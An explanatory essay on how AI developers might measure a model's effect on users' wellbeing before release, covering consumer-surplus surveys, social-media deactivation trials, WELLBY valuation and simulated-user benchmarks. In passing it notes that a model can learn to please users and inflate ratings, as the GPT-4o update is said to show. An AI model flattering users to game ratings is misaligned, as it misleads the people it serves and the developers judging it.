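Here uᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, n is the number of people, and ρ sets how much priority to give to those who are worst off. When ρ is zero, the formula is a plain average. Suppose a new model raises the wellbeing of nine users from 7 to 7.2 and lowers that of a tenth, who was already struggling, from 4 to 3. The plain average rises from 6.70 to 6.78, but with ρ at 2 the result falls from about 6.5 to 6.3. The two calculations use the same data and differ only in ρ, which reflects a moral judgment about how much the tenth user's loss should count.

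Fleurbaey doubts that a society with many moral views could ever agree on one index. He proposes publishing several, each built on a different serious view of what matters and each with its own dashboard to explain the result. This would suit release decisions quite well. If a model comes out ahead under every reasonable set of weights, leaders can make that decision without settling the argument about weights. If the result depends on the weights, they at least know which value judgment they are making.

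### Which indicators suit a release decision

A good national statistic can still be of little use in deciding whether to release a model. Healthy life expectancy is among the most important figures on the UN list, but it would barely change in the year after a launch, whatever effect the model had. An indicator for release decisions has to pass four tests.

A measure has to be sensitive enough to AI use to show a real effect on users. It has to produce results within months, because a company may have replaced the model by the time slower results arrive. The same question has to give results that people can compare across models, across countries and with the general population. The measure also has to be hard to fake, both for a developer that wants a good score and for a model that has learned to please users.

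Several of the UN indicators run two to four years late because surveying whole countries and publishing the results takes time. This delay is less of an obstacle for a developer, which can ask its own users the same questions and get answers in weeks. If it keeps the official wording, it can also compare those answers with national figures.

The table applies the four tests to nine candidates. Sensitivity is the hardest to judge in advance, and only trials can determine it.

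| Candidate | Account of wellbeing | Sensitive to AI use? | Results within months? | Comparable? | Hard to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | Preferences | Yes | Yes, within days | Poorly, since products differ | No |
| Payment wanted to give up the model | Preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes, in money | Partly; dependence also raises it |
| Life satisfaction (UN list) | Experience | Weakly, since much else affects it | Yes, by survey | Yes, over 140 countries | Partly |
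| Lonely "a lot of the day yesterday" (UN list) | Experience | Probably | Yes, by survey | Yes, over 140 countries | Partly |
| Time with friends in person | Capabilities, indirectly | Probably | Yes, by diary | Fairly well | Fairly |
| Having someone to count on | Capabilities | Probably, but slowly | Perhaps within a year | Fairly well | Fairly |
| Work done without AI | Capabilities | Yes | Yes, in a term or so | Within one subject | Yes, under supervision |
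| Technology skills (UN list) | Capabilities | Unclear, since AI can do the tasks | No, from official data | About half of countries | No |
| Trust in other people (UN list) | A condition of society | Very slowly | No, from official data | 56% of countries | Partly |

Testing people on supervised work without AI is the best of the candidate measures. It measures something people care about, and a model can't get a good result just by being likeable, because people do the work without it. Each skill needs a separate test, so a developer would have to choose a few that matter widely, such as writing or programming.

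Loneliness is the most useful of the UN indicators here. Its one serious flaw is that a chatbot may relieve the feeling while the person's friendships keep fading, as may have happened to the man in the new city. Asking about time spent with friends as well would catch that. Life satisfaction is worth including because it might reflect effects that nobody thought to ask about.

Thumbs-up ratings are by far the fastest and cheapest measure to collect, but the GPT-4o update showed they are weak evidence that a model is good for people.

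### Who decides what a good life is

Many people will object that using these measures in release decisions is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. If an adult would rather talk to a chatbot than go out with friends, that is arguably nobody else's business. A technology company knows very little about that person's life and has its own reasons to favor some views of what is good for them. A state that held back products because it disapproved of how people enjoyed them would be worse, because it can force its view on everyone.

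The objection is strong, but measuring nothing would not make a developer neutral. A company that relies on ratings and usage figures, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, has in effect adopted a crude version of the preference account, and users had no say in that choice either.

Paternalism is also a matter of degree. Publishing a finding about loneliness takes away no one's choices. Changing a model's default behavior takes away little if users can change it back. Refusing to release the model removes the option for every adult who would have used it well, so it needs much stronger evidence of much more serious harm. The objection to paternalism is weaker for children, because most people think adults should protect children from some of the choices they make.

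One way to avoid leaving out anyone's idea of the good life is to measure many aspects of life. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) do this in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, using Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities approach. They start from a broad list of capabilities, keep those that fit the AI system's purpose, and record the system's effects on a "Human Impact Scorecard". One of their examples is a hospital choosing between two systems that look for eye disease, one that misses more cases and one that raises more false alarms.

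This works well for the hospital, since nearly everyone agrees on what medicine is for. It is harder with a frontier model, which has no single purpose to guide the choice because people use it for homework, companionship, coding and much else. Fleurbaey also disputes that capabilities are neutral, because they represent only one of the main schools of thought about what society should aim for.

A developer could also let users set their own goals. It could ask volunteers at the start what they want from the model, perhaps to learn bookkeeping or to feel less alone, and ask three months later how far they have got. The score would be the share of people who made progress towards their goal. This approach is less open to the charge of paternalism than the other options here. But people may pick easy goals, or change them without saying so to match what the model gave them. The score would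 also leave out effects on other people, such as friends who no longer see them.

A company could also publish a dashboard of measures and let parents, schools, regulators and users apply their own weights. This is probably worth doing whatever else the company does, but someone would still have to choose which measures to include, and the company would still have to decide whether to release the model.

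The most cautious reply is to let wellbeing evidence restrict a release only when it shows a harm that nearly everyone recognizes, such as suicidal despair or a dependence that people want to escape and can't. Like the minimum standards that Alkire and colleagues recommend, this approach aims to keep people from falling below a certain level rather than push them towards anyone's ideal.

Such a rule leaves out smaller losses, even when they affect millions of people. The man in the new city, for example, would count as harmed only if he became seriously distressed, or if he wanted to cut down on the chatbot and couldn't. Benefits also need to be assessed separately, or a model that comforts many people and harms a few would look purely harmful.

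## Estimating benefits in money

A developer weighing a model's benefits against harms such as loneliness needs to estimate the benefits, and economists usually do this in money. In the best-known estimate for AI, the benefit to American users was $172 billion a year in early 2026. The estimate uses one survey question and a fairly simple curve, so readers can check most of the steps.

### What people would want for giving up AI

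Economists can estimate consumer surplus (the value people get above what they pay) for most products from how sales change with price. A free chatbot has no price to change, so researchers ask people how much they value it instead.

They can ask for the most a person would pay to get something (willingness to pay) or the least she would take to give it up (willingness to accept, or WTA). The evening student from the first section wants at least $40 a month to give up her AI tutor. But if the company started charging for it, she might pay only $15 a month, because that is all she can spare. Her income limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for.

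Economists generally prefer WTA for things people already have, because it measures what would make up for the loss. It also accounts for the price. If the student paid for a subscription, giving up the tutor would save her the fee, so she would ask for less compensation.

Whether to ask people about willingness to accept (WTA) or willingness to pay depends on what the developer is deciding. WTA fits well when the decision is whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal takes away something people have. Before a launch, nobody has the new model, so willingness to pay seems more relevant, and it usually gives a smaller figure.

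GDP-B uses valuations like these to adjust economic growth. The method, described in *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025), adds an estimated income from free goods to people's ordinary income and compares the totals over time. Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year for two years and in the second year also gets a free service it values at $500. Its total income grows by 1%. Counting Facebook this way adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to American growth between 2003 and 2017.

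### From one question to $172 billion

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three colleagues applied the method to AI in a paper that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in April 2026. They had surveyed about 1,900 American AI users in March, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no.

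One such answer reveals little about the person who gave it. But with about 270 answers for each amount, the researchers could estimate what share of users would accept any payment in between. They did this by fitting a logit curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1:

P(p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here P(p) is the share of users who would accept p dollars. The number α determines the share who would accept $1, and β determines how quickly acceptance rises with the payment.

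The median is the payment that half of users would accept. P(p) equals one half when α + β ln p is zero, so the median is exp(−α/β). In March 2026 it was about $11 a month.

The mean is the area under the curve for the users who refuse, up to the highest offer:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − P(p)] dp

A small example shows why the area equals the average. Suppose four users would want $5, $10, $25 and $400. All four refuse any offer below $5, three refuse offers between $5 and $10, two refuse between $10 and $25, and one refuses between $25 and $400. The area is the width of each range times the share of users who refuse, summed over the ranges. That is 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.5 + 375 × 0.25, or $110, which is also the average of the four amounts. The user who wants $400 contributes $100 of it.

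For real users the mean was $124.50 a month. The researchers multiplied it by their estimate of 115.33 million American adults who use generative AI, and then by 12 months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172 billion

The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion, from a mean of $98 and 98.78 million users. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $20 billion from new users, and the remaining $5 billion from the two together. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson that gave an earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024.

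By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from having more users. The average could have fallen without anyone valuing AI less than before, if people who started later had less use for it.

### How much depends on the keenest users

The mean of $124.50 is the right figure for calculating total value, but a typical user would give up every AI tool for a month for only $11. This gap means that a minority of users account for most of the value.

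The median and mean give a rough estimate of how small that minority is. Together they imply that α is about −1 and β about 0.41. On that curve, about 29% of users would want more than $100 a month, and they account for over 90% of the $172 billion.

The total also depends heavily on the researchers' decision to cap each person's valuation at $500. They describe this cap as conservative, since 12% of people in the survey refused even $500 and some of them might have wanted far more. But the same curve would give a total of about $89 billion with a cap of $200, and about $279 billion with a cap of $1,000. Because β is below 1, the area under the curve grows without end as the cap rises, so the average valuation would be infinite without one.

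The curve may also be too high for large sums, because it implies that about 18% of users would refuse $500. A refusal is hard to interpret, since the person may need AI to keep a job or may have found the question silly.

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and the researchers acknowledge that people can be careless about imaginary payments. This error might make the total too low. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when people stood to lose access as when the question was hypothetical. A trial with real payments could settle whether the same holds for AI.

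The medians are inconsistent, both within the paper and between surveys. The paper's table gives $3.39 for 2025, but its text also gives $2.27, so the typical valuation either tripled or grew fivefold by March 2026. A smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of only $0.52 for all AI tools. Preliminary results that Brynjolfsson presented in May 2025, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, put the median for ChatGPT alone at $25 a month. Users should value all AI tools together at least as much as ChatGPT alone, so differences between the surveys must explain some of the gap.

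The larger problem for a release decision is that the survey asked about losing every AI tool. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know how much better off people would be with it than with the best alternative. If the evening student could switch to another free tutor nearly as good, losing hers might cost her only $3 a month. The researchers found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that an average user can easily replace one with another.

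A developer could estimate this smaller value directly by giving volunteers a new model for a few weeks, then offering each a random payment to go back to the old one for a month, and paying those who accept. The result would probably be far less than $124.50 a month, but it would measure the benefit that delaying the release puts off.

The Stanford researchers leave out several effects that could change the balance, including addiction, gains and losses of expertise, and faster scientific discovery. They also leave out the companies' profits, and they say that theirs is not a full analysis of welfare.

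Loss of expertise is a particular problem because it can raise the measured benefit. Suppose a programmer would at first give up AI for $50 a month. Two years later, he can barely write code without it and would want $300. His consumer surplus has risen by $3,000 a year, but part of that increase may reflect skills he has lost. WTA correctly measures how much he would now lose if the tool disappeared, but not how much better off he is than if he had never started using it.

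### Facebook users who felt better after leaving

Researchers have tested whether people who want a large payment to give something up are better off with it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a deactivation experiment, a trial that pays randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a time. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want for leaving Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median answer was $100. They then randomly chose some of the 61% who wanted less than $102 and paid them to leave.

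People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though they also watched more television alone. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarized. Their subjective wellbeing improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, whereas the valuation of $100 a month would suggest a loss. After the trial, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and valued it less. The researchers conclude that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus.

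Someone who trusts people's choices can answer that mood isn't the only thing people want. Users may be willing to feel slightly worse in order to follow the news or keep in touch with distant relatives. That could explain why they asked for so much money at first, but it doesn't easily explain why they asked for less after a month without the service. It seems more likely that some of them had overestimated how much they would miss it.

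Brynjolfsson's research is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. In a study with Facebook's owner, Meta, about 40,000 users in 13 countries received offers of money to leave Facebook for a month, each with a one in 50 chance of being real. About 400 people took the money and left. Two years later, 92.7% of them were active on Facebook, compared with 92.9% of everyone else. If leaving had shown most of them that they were better off without it, more of them would presumably have stayed away. But Brynjolfsson also cites an estimate that poor self-control causes 31% of social media use, so their return doesn't prove that they benefit from Facebook.

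The trial by Allcott and colleagues left out everyone who wanted $102 or more to give up Facebook, and they may be the people who benefit most from it. The same limit would matter a great deal in a trial of AI, because users who want more than about $100 a month account for nearly all of the estimated value in the AI survey. A deactivation experiment that could afford to pay only users who want less might find that they felt fine without AI, and still reveal very little about the estimated $172 billion.

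### When users wish that nobody had the product

People may also pay to keep a product because everyone around them has it. A student who dislikes Instagram might still want to be paid to quit by herself, because she would hate being the only one who misses party invitations. She might be glad if the whole campus quit together.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with American college students in the summer of 2023. The main results cover 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and some non-users of each. Each student made a series of choices that narrowed down how much money they would want, or give up, in three situations. In the first, only the student left the platform for four weeks. In the second, the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the university to leave. In the third, all the participating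 students left, including the one making the choice.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted to leave after others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would choose for everyone to leave, without being paid | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

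The usual method would value TikTok at $55 for each user over the four weeks. But that figure compares having TikTok with being left out while others still have it. To find out whether students are better off because TikTok exists, one has to compare it with a world in which nobody has it:

value of using it alone = value of its existence − value of being a non-user while others use it

An average user is $55 better off using TikTok than being the only student without it, but $24 worse off than if the whole campus did without it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than the whole campus doing without it. Students keep using the app because quitting alone would leave them worse off, even though they would be better off if everyone quit. The researchers call this a product market trap.

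A general dislike of apps probably can't explain the results for TikTok, whether the students disliked technology companies or were tired of seeing their friends on their phones. The researchers ran the same experiment with 272 users of map apps, which people don't generally use to keep up with friends. These users put a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them.

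The evidence for Instagram is weaker. Fewer than half of its users would choose for everyone to leave for four weeks, and the median user would want to be paid about $10 to agree to it. But on the broader question, Instagram users were much more likely than TikTok users to prefer a world without their platform. The two questions differ, but a regulator would want to know which answer to believe.

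These estimates have other limitations. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused may have liked the platforms more. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram study had, on average, given it about a 45% chance of happening, so they saw it as a real possibility.

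The results are also hard to reconcile with the Facebook trial, in which people who left while their friends stayed felt slightly better on average. They should have felt worse if being the only one to leave is so unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues allow that people may overestimate how left out they would feel, which could explain the difference. If so, students who knew this might be able to leave without waiting for others to do the same.

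AI could create similar traps. A job applicant may want an AI writing tool mainly because other applicants have one. If all of them would pay $20 a month for that reason, a survey would record a large benefit, even though none of them had gained an advantage over the others.

The closest experiments on AI are in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues studied about 2,000 parents in their two main experiments, because parents often decide which tools their teenagers can use. They asked how much each parent would pay for a teenager to have a three-month AI subscription worth $60 if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in the state used AI. Parents had a chance of actually getting the subscription, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did.

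The researchers also told some parents about a trial in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but they would still pay about as much for the subscription. However, 57% of them would prefer that no student use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not read about the trial.

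Pressure to keep up seems a better explanation than that higher use by other teenagers persuaded parents AI was good. In follow-up experiments, higher use by other teenagers did not significantly change how parents rated AI's quality or whether they wanted a ban. When the researchers asked parents why they let their children use AI while favouring a ban, the most common kind of answer was about not falling behind.

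This is good evidence that other people's use raises what parents will pay. It is weaker evidence of a trap, because the question about a ban was hypothetical and parents gave up nothing by agreeing to one. Most parents who had not seen the warning did not want a ban. The study also concerns schoolwork, where students compete for grades, and its results may not apply to people who use AI to plan meals or translate a letter.

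*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) directs its policy advice mainly at features that make people afraid of being left out. A company can raise the measured surplus from its product by making life harder for people without it. A developer that used willingness to accept (WTA) to justify its releases would have an incentive to do the same. To guard against this, it could also ask users whether they would rather that they and everyone around them had the new feature or that nobody did.

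### A broader measure in money

Consumer surplus values one product at a time. In 2016 the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed a measure called consumption-equivalent welfare, which values a whole country's living conditions in money. They imagine someone about to live as a random person in a country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. The measure is the share of average American consumption that would make that person equally happy to live as a random American instead.

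In the simplest version of their formula, expected wellbeing over a lifetime is

U = e × (ū + ln c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The constant ū sets how much an extra year of life is worth. Jones and Klenow found that Western Europe had about 67% of American income per person but about 85% of American welfare, because Europeans lived longer, had more free time and had more equal consumption.

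A forecaster could use the formula to judge AI's effect on a country. Suppose AI raises average consumption by 5% but increases inequality, so that σ² goes from 0.50 to 0.56. The rise in consumption adds about 0.049 to the part in brackets, and the rise in inequality subtracts 0.03. If life expectancy and leisure stay the same, the combined effect is equivalent to raising everyone's consumption by only about 1.9%.

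Like other national figures, this one is more useful for comparing possible futures than for deciding on a single release. The formula also has no term for friendship or loneliness. If AI gave people an extra hour of free time each day, the measured gain would be the same whether they spent that hour with friends or alone.

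## Measuring life satisfaction and giving it a value

Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is one way to find out whether they gain more from an extra hour with friends than from an hour alone. Many governments already ask this, and the British government also puts a money value on the answers. A developer could use that value to express a small drop in its users' satisfaction in pounds and compare it with the benefits of a model. The arithmetic is simple, but several of the numbers in it are open to dispute.

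### What the surveys ask

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) covers life satisfaction, mood and people's sense that what they do is worthwhile. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends questions for each, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the exact wording of the life satisfaction question and shortened versions of the others.

| What it measures | Question | 0 means | 10 means |
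|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | Not at all satisfied | Completely satisfied |
| Sense of purpose | How worthwhile are the things you do in your life? | Not at all worthwhile | Completely worthwhile |
| Mood | How happy, worried, calm or sad did you feel yesterday? | Not at all | All of the time |

Life satisfaction and daily mood can change independently. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans twice for *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (2014). They found that people with higher incomes were clearly more satisfied with their lives, but that mood on the previous day had no consistent relation to income. An AI tool that raised people's pay might therefore raise their life satisfaction without making their days more pleasant.

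If space allows only one question, the OECD recommends life satisfaction, which nearly 90% of its member countries were already measuring by 2023. Questions about how people felt yesterday need large surveys, because a person may have had an unusual day. The OECD advises against using them with fewer than 2,000 people and prefers at least 5,000. This is one reason the OECD (2025) removed them from its shortest set of questions, though it still considers them valid.

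Small details of a survey can affect the answers. People tend to give higher ratings by phone than in person, and several studies have found lower ratings online. A developer that polled its users in an app and compared them with a national phone survey could find a difference that had nothing to do with AI. The developer should ask about life satisfaction near the start, before any question that might provoke strong feelings.

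### How far to trust the answers

Researchers check reliability by asking the same people the same question a few weeks apart. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Kapteyn and colleagues cite earlier estimates of about 0.6 for a single question on life satisfaction and 0.8 for a scale of five questions. For a four-question mood scale, *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports a correlation of 0.54 after four to seven weeks, from a small sample. Some of the difference between the two sets of mood answers must be real, since moods change.

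A single answer is therefore a poor guide to how one person is doing. In a survey of thousands, though, random errors mostly cancel out, and it matters more whether the answers correspond to anything real.

Satisfaction scores do seem to predict later events in people's lives. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for at least 20 years. They tested whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital the next year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a list of facts about the person, including income, education and employment. The margins were often tiny. For house moves in Germany, the model with the satisfaction score explained 9.1%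 of the variation and the model with the list explained 8.9%.

These ratings covered one part of life, so they only indirectly support the question about life as a whole. But the OECD reports that life satisfaction also correlates with later health, success at work and voting. Unemployment has one of the clearest links to life satisfaction. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), from Britain's finance ministry, cites an estimate that unemployed people in the UK are 0.46 points less satisfied than people in work, on top of any effect of losing their wages. The Treasury has high confidence in this link, partly because researchers find it when a plant closes and people lose their jobs through no fault of their own.

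### From points to pounds

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Raising one person's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces one WELLBY, and so does raising ten people's by a tenth of a point for one year. The Treasury values each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

The low figure comes from health policy. The British government values a year in full health at £60,000 in 2014 prices, which the Treasury updates to £70,158 for 2019. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8. The Treasury assumes that a life no better than death would rate 1, so a healthy year is worth seven points:

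£70,158 / (8 − 1) = £10,023

The assumption about the bottom of the scale is uncertain. A small British study put the bottom at about 2, which would raise the result to £11,693.

The high figure comes from the effect of income. Each extra pound matters less to people as they get richer, so the Treasury assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. If M is average earnings and β is the effect of log income on satisfaction, then

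value of one point = M / β = £30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649

A 1% raise is worth about £307 to an average earner and increases life satisfaction by about 0.02 points. At that rate, a full point is worth over £15,000. If income had half that effect on satisfaction, the value would double to about £31,000.

The Treasury rounds the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and recommends the midpoint, £13,000. Either method could be wrong by more than the £6,000 gap between them. The Treasury uses the same value for everyone, so a point of satisfaction counts equally for rich and poor people.

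The 2021 edition of the wellbeing guidance is still current. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the general guidance on assessing public spending, keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for its value. When an MP asked in June whether the wellbeing guidance would be updated, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, did not announce a new edition, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). But the government has paid for research on money values for a set of social and community benefits, according to a January notice on the procurement site Contracts Finder (2026).

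The £13,000 needs updating before use today. The Treasury's formula multiplies it by the ratio of current prices to 2019 prices, and then by the same ratio for real GDP per person, raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 25% and real GDP per person by 2%, for example, a WELLBY would be worth about £16,700.

Valuing harm with WELLBYs can give quite different answers from asking people what they would pay. When one water company estimated the harm of sewage flooding a customer's home, the WELLBY method gave £145,220 per property, compared with £101,500 from a survey of customers. The Treasury points out that the WELLBY estimate came from people whose homes had flooded, while the survey asked about a hypothetical risk.

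### A small loss for 10 million people

Suppose a trial finds that a new AI model lowers its users' life satisfaction by 0.05 points on average. If 10 million people use it and the effect lasts a year, the loss is

0.05 × 10,000,000 = 500,000 WELLBYs

500,000 × £13,000 = £6.5 billion

The Treasury's range would give between £5 billion and £8 billion. If the effect lasted only three months, the central figure would be about £1.6 billion.

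That is £650 for each user, for a change that few of them would notice. About 1.1 million people would lose the same number of WELLBYs in total from a year of unemployment, leaving aside their lost wages. Many people would say that mass unemployment is much worse than a slight dip in the mood of 10 million chatbot users, but the WELLBY method treats them as equal because it adds up points regardless of who loses them. The average could also hide a serious loss for a few users, so a developer should check how the answers are spread before relying on the total.

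Such a small effect is also hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2 points and the trial has 10,000 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a loss of about 0.105 points to a gain of 0.005, or from a loss of £13.7 billion to a gain of £0.7 billion. This is much wider than the range between the Treasury's low and high values. Asking everyone the same question before the trial would narrow the interval. If people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.6, it would be about a fifth narrower, running from a loss of £12.3 billion to a loss of £0.7 billion.

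The Treasury itself is wary of using life satisfaction to assess minor changes, such as a few more trips to the cinema, and has almost no confidence in very small trials of fairly trivial changes. The difference between two versions of a chatbot might be trivial, even though using one daily probably isn't.

Many studies report their results in SDs, and a developer would need to convert these into points:

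effect in points = effect in SDs × SD of life satisfaction in points

An effect of 0.025 SD is 0.05 points if the SD is 2 points, but 0.04 points if the SD is 1.6. Using the smaller SD would reduce the loss in the example from £6.5 billion to £5.2 billion, so the SD should come from people like those in the study.

The conversion can be applied to the Facebook trial in the last section. The improvement of 0.09 SD was on a measure that combines several questions, but if life satisfaction rose by the same amount and its SD was 2 points, the gain was 0.18 points. Over four weeks that is about 0.014 WELLBYs, worth £180, although the median user had wanted to be paid $100 to leave Facebook.

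A change in loneliness has to be converted into life satisfaction before it can be expressed in WELLBYs. Suppose a trial finds that a chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.05 steps on a scale from 1 to 5. The Treasury cites a British estimate that people who are "occasionally" lonely are 0.7 points less satisfied with life than people who are "hardly ever" lonely, and these two answers are one step apart on that scale. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.7 gives a loss of 0.035 points per user. For 10 million users over a year, that is 350,000 WELLBYs, or about £4.6 billion.

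The 0.7 is the weak part, because the Treasury describes its causality as "unclear". Loneliness may make people dissatisfied, but people who are already unhappy may also withdraw from their friends. If only half of the link is causal, the loss is about £2.3 billion. The trial could avoid this problem by measuring life satisfaction directly. It should not then add the loneliness figure to the result, which would already include any harm that loneliness does to life satisfaction.

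### Does satisfaction rise with income?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had not become happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people judge their income against other people's, so a raise for everyone doesn't make them happier. Another is that they get used to having more.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, and that satisfaction had generally risen as countries grew, although the United States was an exception. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that Stevenson and Wolfers had confused short-term economic fluctuations with long-term growth, and that the link between growth and satisfaction disappeared over ten years or more. Kapteyn and colleagues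 cite the dispute as a prominent example of conflicting findings from life satisfaction questions.

The dispute affects the value of a WELLBY because the Treasury's high figure depends on how much income raises satisfaction. The smaller that effect, the more money it takes to raise satisfaction by a point. If a general rise in incomes barely raised average satisfaction, no realistic amount of economic growth could make up for a loss of 500,000 WELLBYs.

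Long-term national trends in life satisfaction matter much less when measuring the effect of a model, because a trial compares two groups in the same country over the same few months and the trends affect both equally. But people's tendency to compare themselves with others still matters. Students who get a good AI tutor in a trial may be pleased partly because they are ahead of their classmates, and that part of the gain would disappear once everyone had the tutor.

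### Do the points mean the same thing?

A person who answers 8 is presumably more satisfied than one who answers 7, but nobody knows whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang proved that this uncertainty can make even a simple comparison of averages unreliable.

Suppose everyone in one group answers 7, while half of another group answers 5 and half answers 8. The first group has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But if answers of 5, 7 and 8 stand for true levels of 5, 6 and 9, the second group has the higher average, 7 against 6. Both readings keep the answers in the same order, and the answers alone can't show which is right.

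The general argument assumes that happiness in each group follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Stretching the top of the scale, by replacing each level x with e^(cx), changes the group's average to

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c grows, the σ² term comes to dominate, so the group with the wider spread eventually ranks higher, even if its mean was lower. Compressing the top of the scale instead favours the group with the narrower spread. Whenever the spreads differ, some way of reading the scale will reverse the ranking.

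The usual reply is that reversing a result often requires a far-fetched reading of the scale. Kaiser and Oswald found that each extra point of satisfaction reduced people's chance of leaving a home or job by roughly the same amount, which suggests that the steps on the scale are about equal. This assumes that people's actions respond evenly to their feelings, and the relationship was only roughly linear. But if people used the numbers haphazardly, it would be hard to explain a roughly linear relationship in three countries. The OECD reviewed the critique and several rebuttals, and concluded that the data are meaningful for policy.

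Random assignment helps because both groups start with about the same spread of scores. If a model lowers everyone's satisfaction by a similar amount, the spread stays the same and the effect is a loss however the scale is interpreted. If the model helps some people and harms others, the spread changes, and whether the average effect is a gain or a loss can again depend on the interpretation. The size of the effect also remains uncertain, because counting WELLBYs treats every point on the scale as equal.

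### Getting used to things, and changing the scale

People adapt to many changes, good and bad. In an illustration from the Treasury, a support programme raises life satisfaction by 0.8 points at first but by only 0.6 after a year. People do not seem to adapt to unemployment, and stay less satisfied for as long as they are out of work. The Treasury assumes that people do not adapt to loneliness either, but says there is no current evidence either way.

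A three-month randomized trial can show that a chatbot made people happier during those months, but not whether they stay happier. Multiplying the effect by four to estimate a full year could overstate a benefit that comes from novelty, or understate a harm that builds up slowly, such as losing touch with friends. A developer could follow both groups for longer, or count only the months it has measured.

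People may also change what they mean by a number. If standards rise across a country, as they may have done in the United States, they should rise about equally in both groups in a trial, and the comparison would still be valid. But a model could change the standards of its users alone. Someone who talks every day to a chatbot that is always patient may start to expect more of friends, and rate the same social life at 6 instead of 7. The trial would record a loss of one point, and it would be hard to tell whether the person's life had got worse or only their standards had changed.

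To test whether a chatbot changes the standards by which people judge their lives, a developer could adapt an OECD question that asks people how satisfied they were a year ago. At the end of a trial, the developer could ask people to rate their lives as they were at the start, and compare these ratings with the ones they gave then. Bad memory would also cause differences, but probably to a similar degree in both groups, so a larger difference among the chatbot's users would suggest that their standards had changed.

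## Testing a model's behaviour before release

A survey of life satisfaction or loneliness needs people who have already used the model. Before anyone has used it, a developer can only test how the model behaves, usually by simulating users. One AI model plays a person with a problem, the new model replies, and another model grades the conversation.

Simulating users puts nobody in crisis at risk, as Transluce points out. It also lets researchers test every model with the same simulated user, which they can't do with real people because no two people have the same conversation.

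### From a worry to a score

In October 2026, researchers at MIT and elsewhere published ImpactBench, which applies this method to subjects ranging from privacy to friendship. One example in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reflects the worry that people who let a chatbot make their decisions will get worse at making them. In it, an imagined learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course, and asks the model to decide.

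The researchers can't see a loss of independence in a transcript, so they need a behaviour they can observe. In this test, they check whether the model invites the learner to weigh the options against their own interests and priorities. The definition has to settle borderline cases in advance. For example, a model that only lists the strengths of each course would fail, because it has done the weighing itself.

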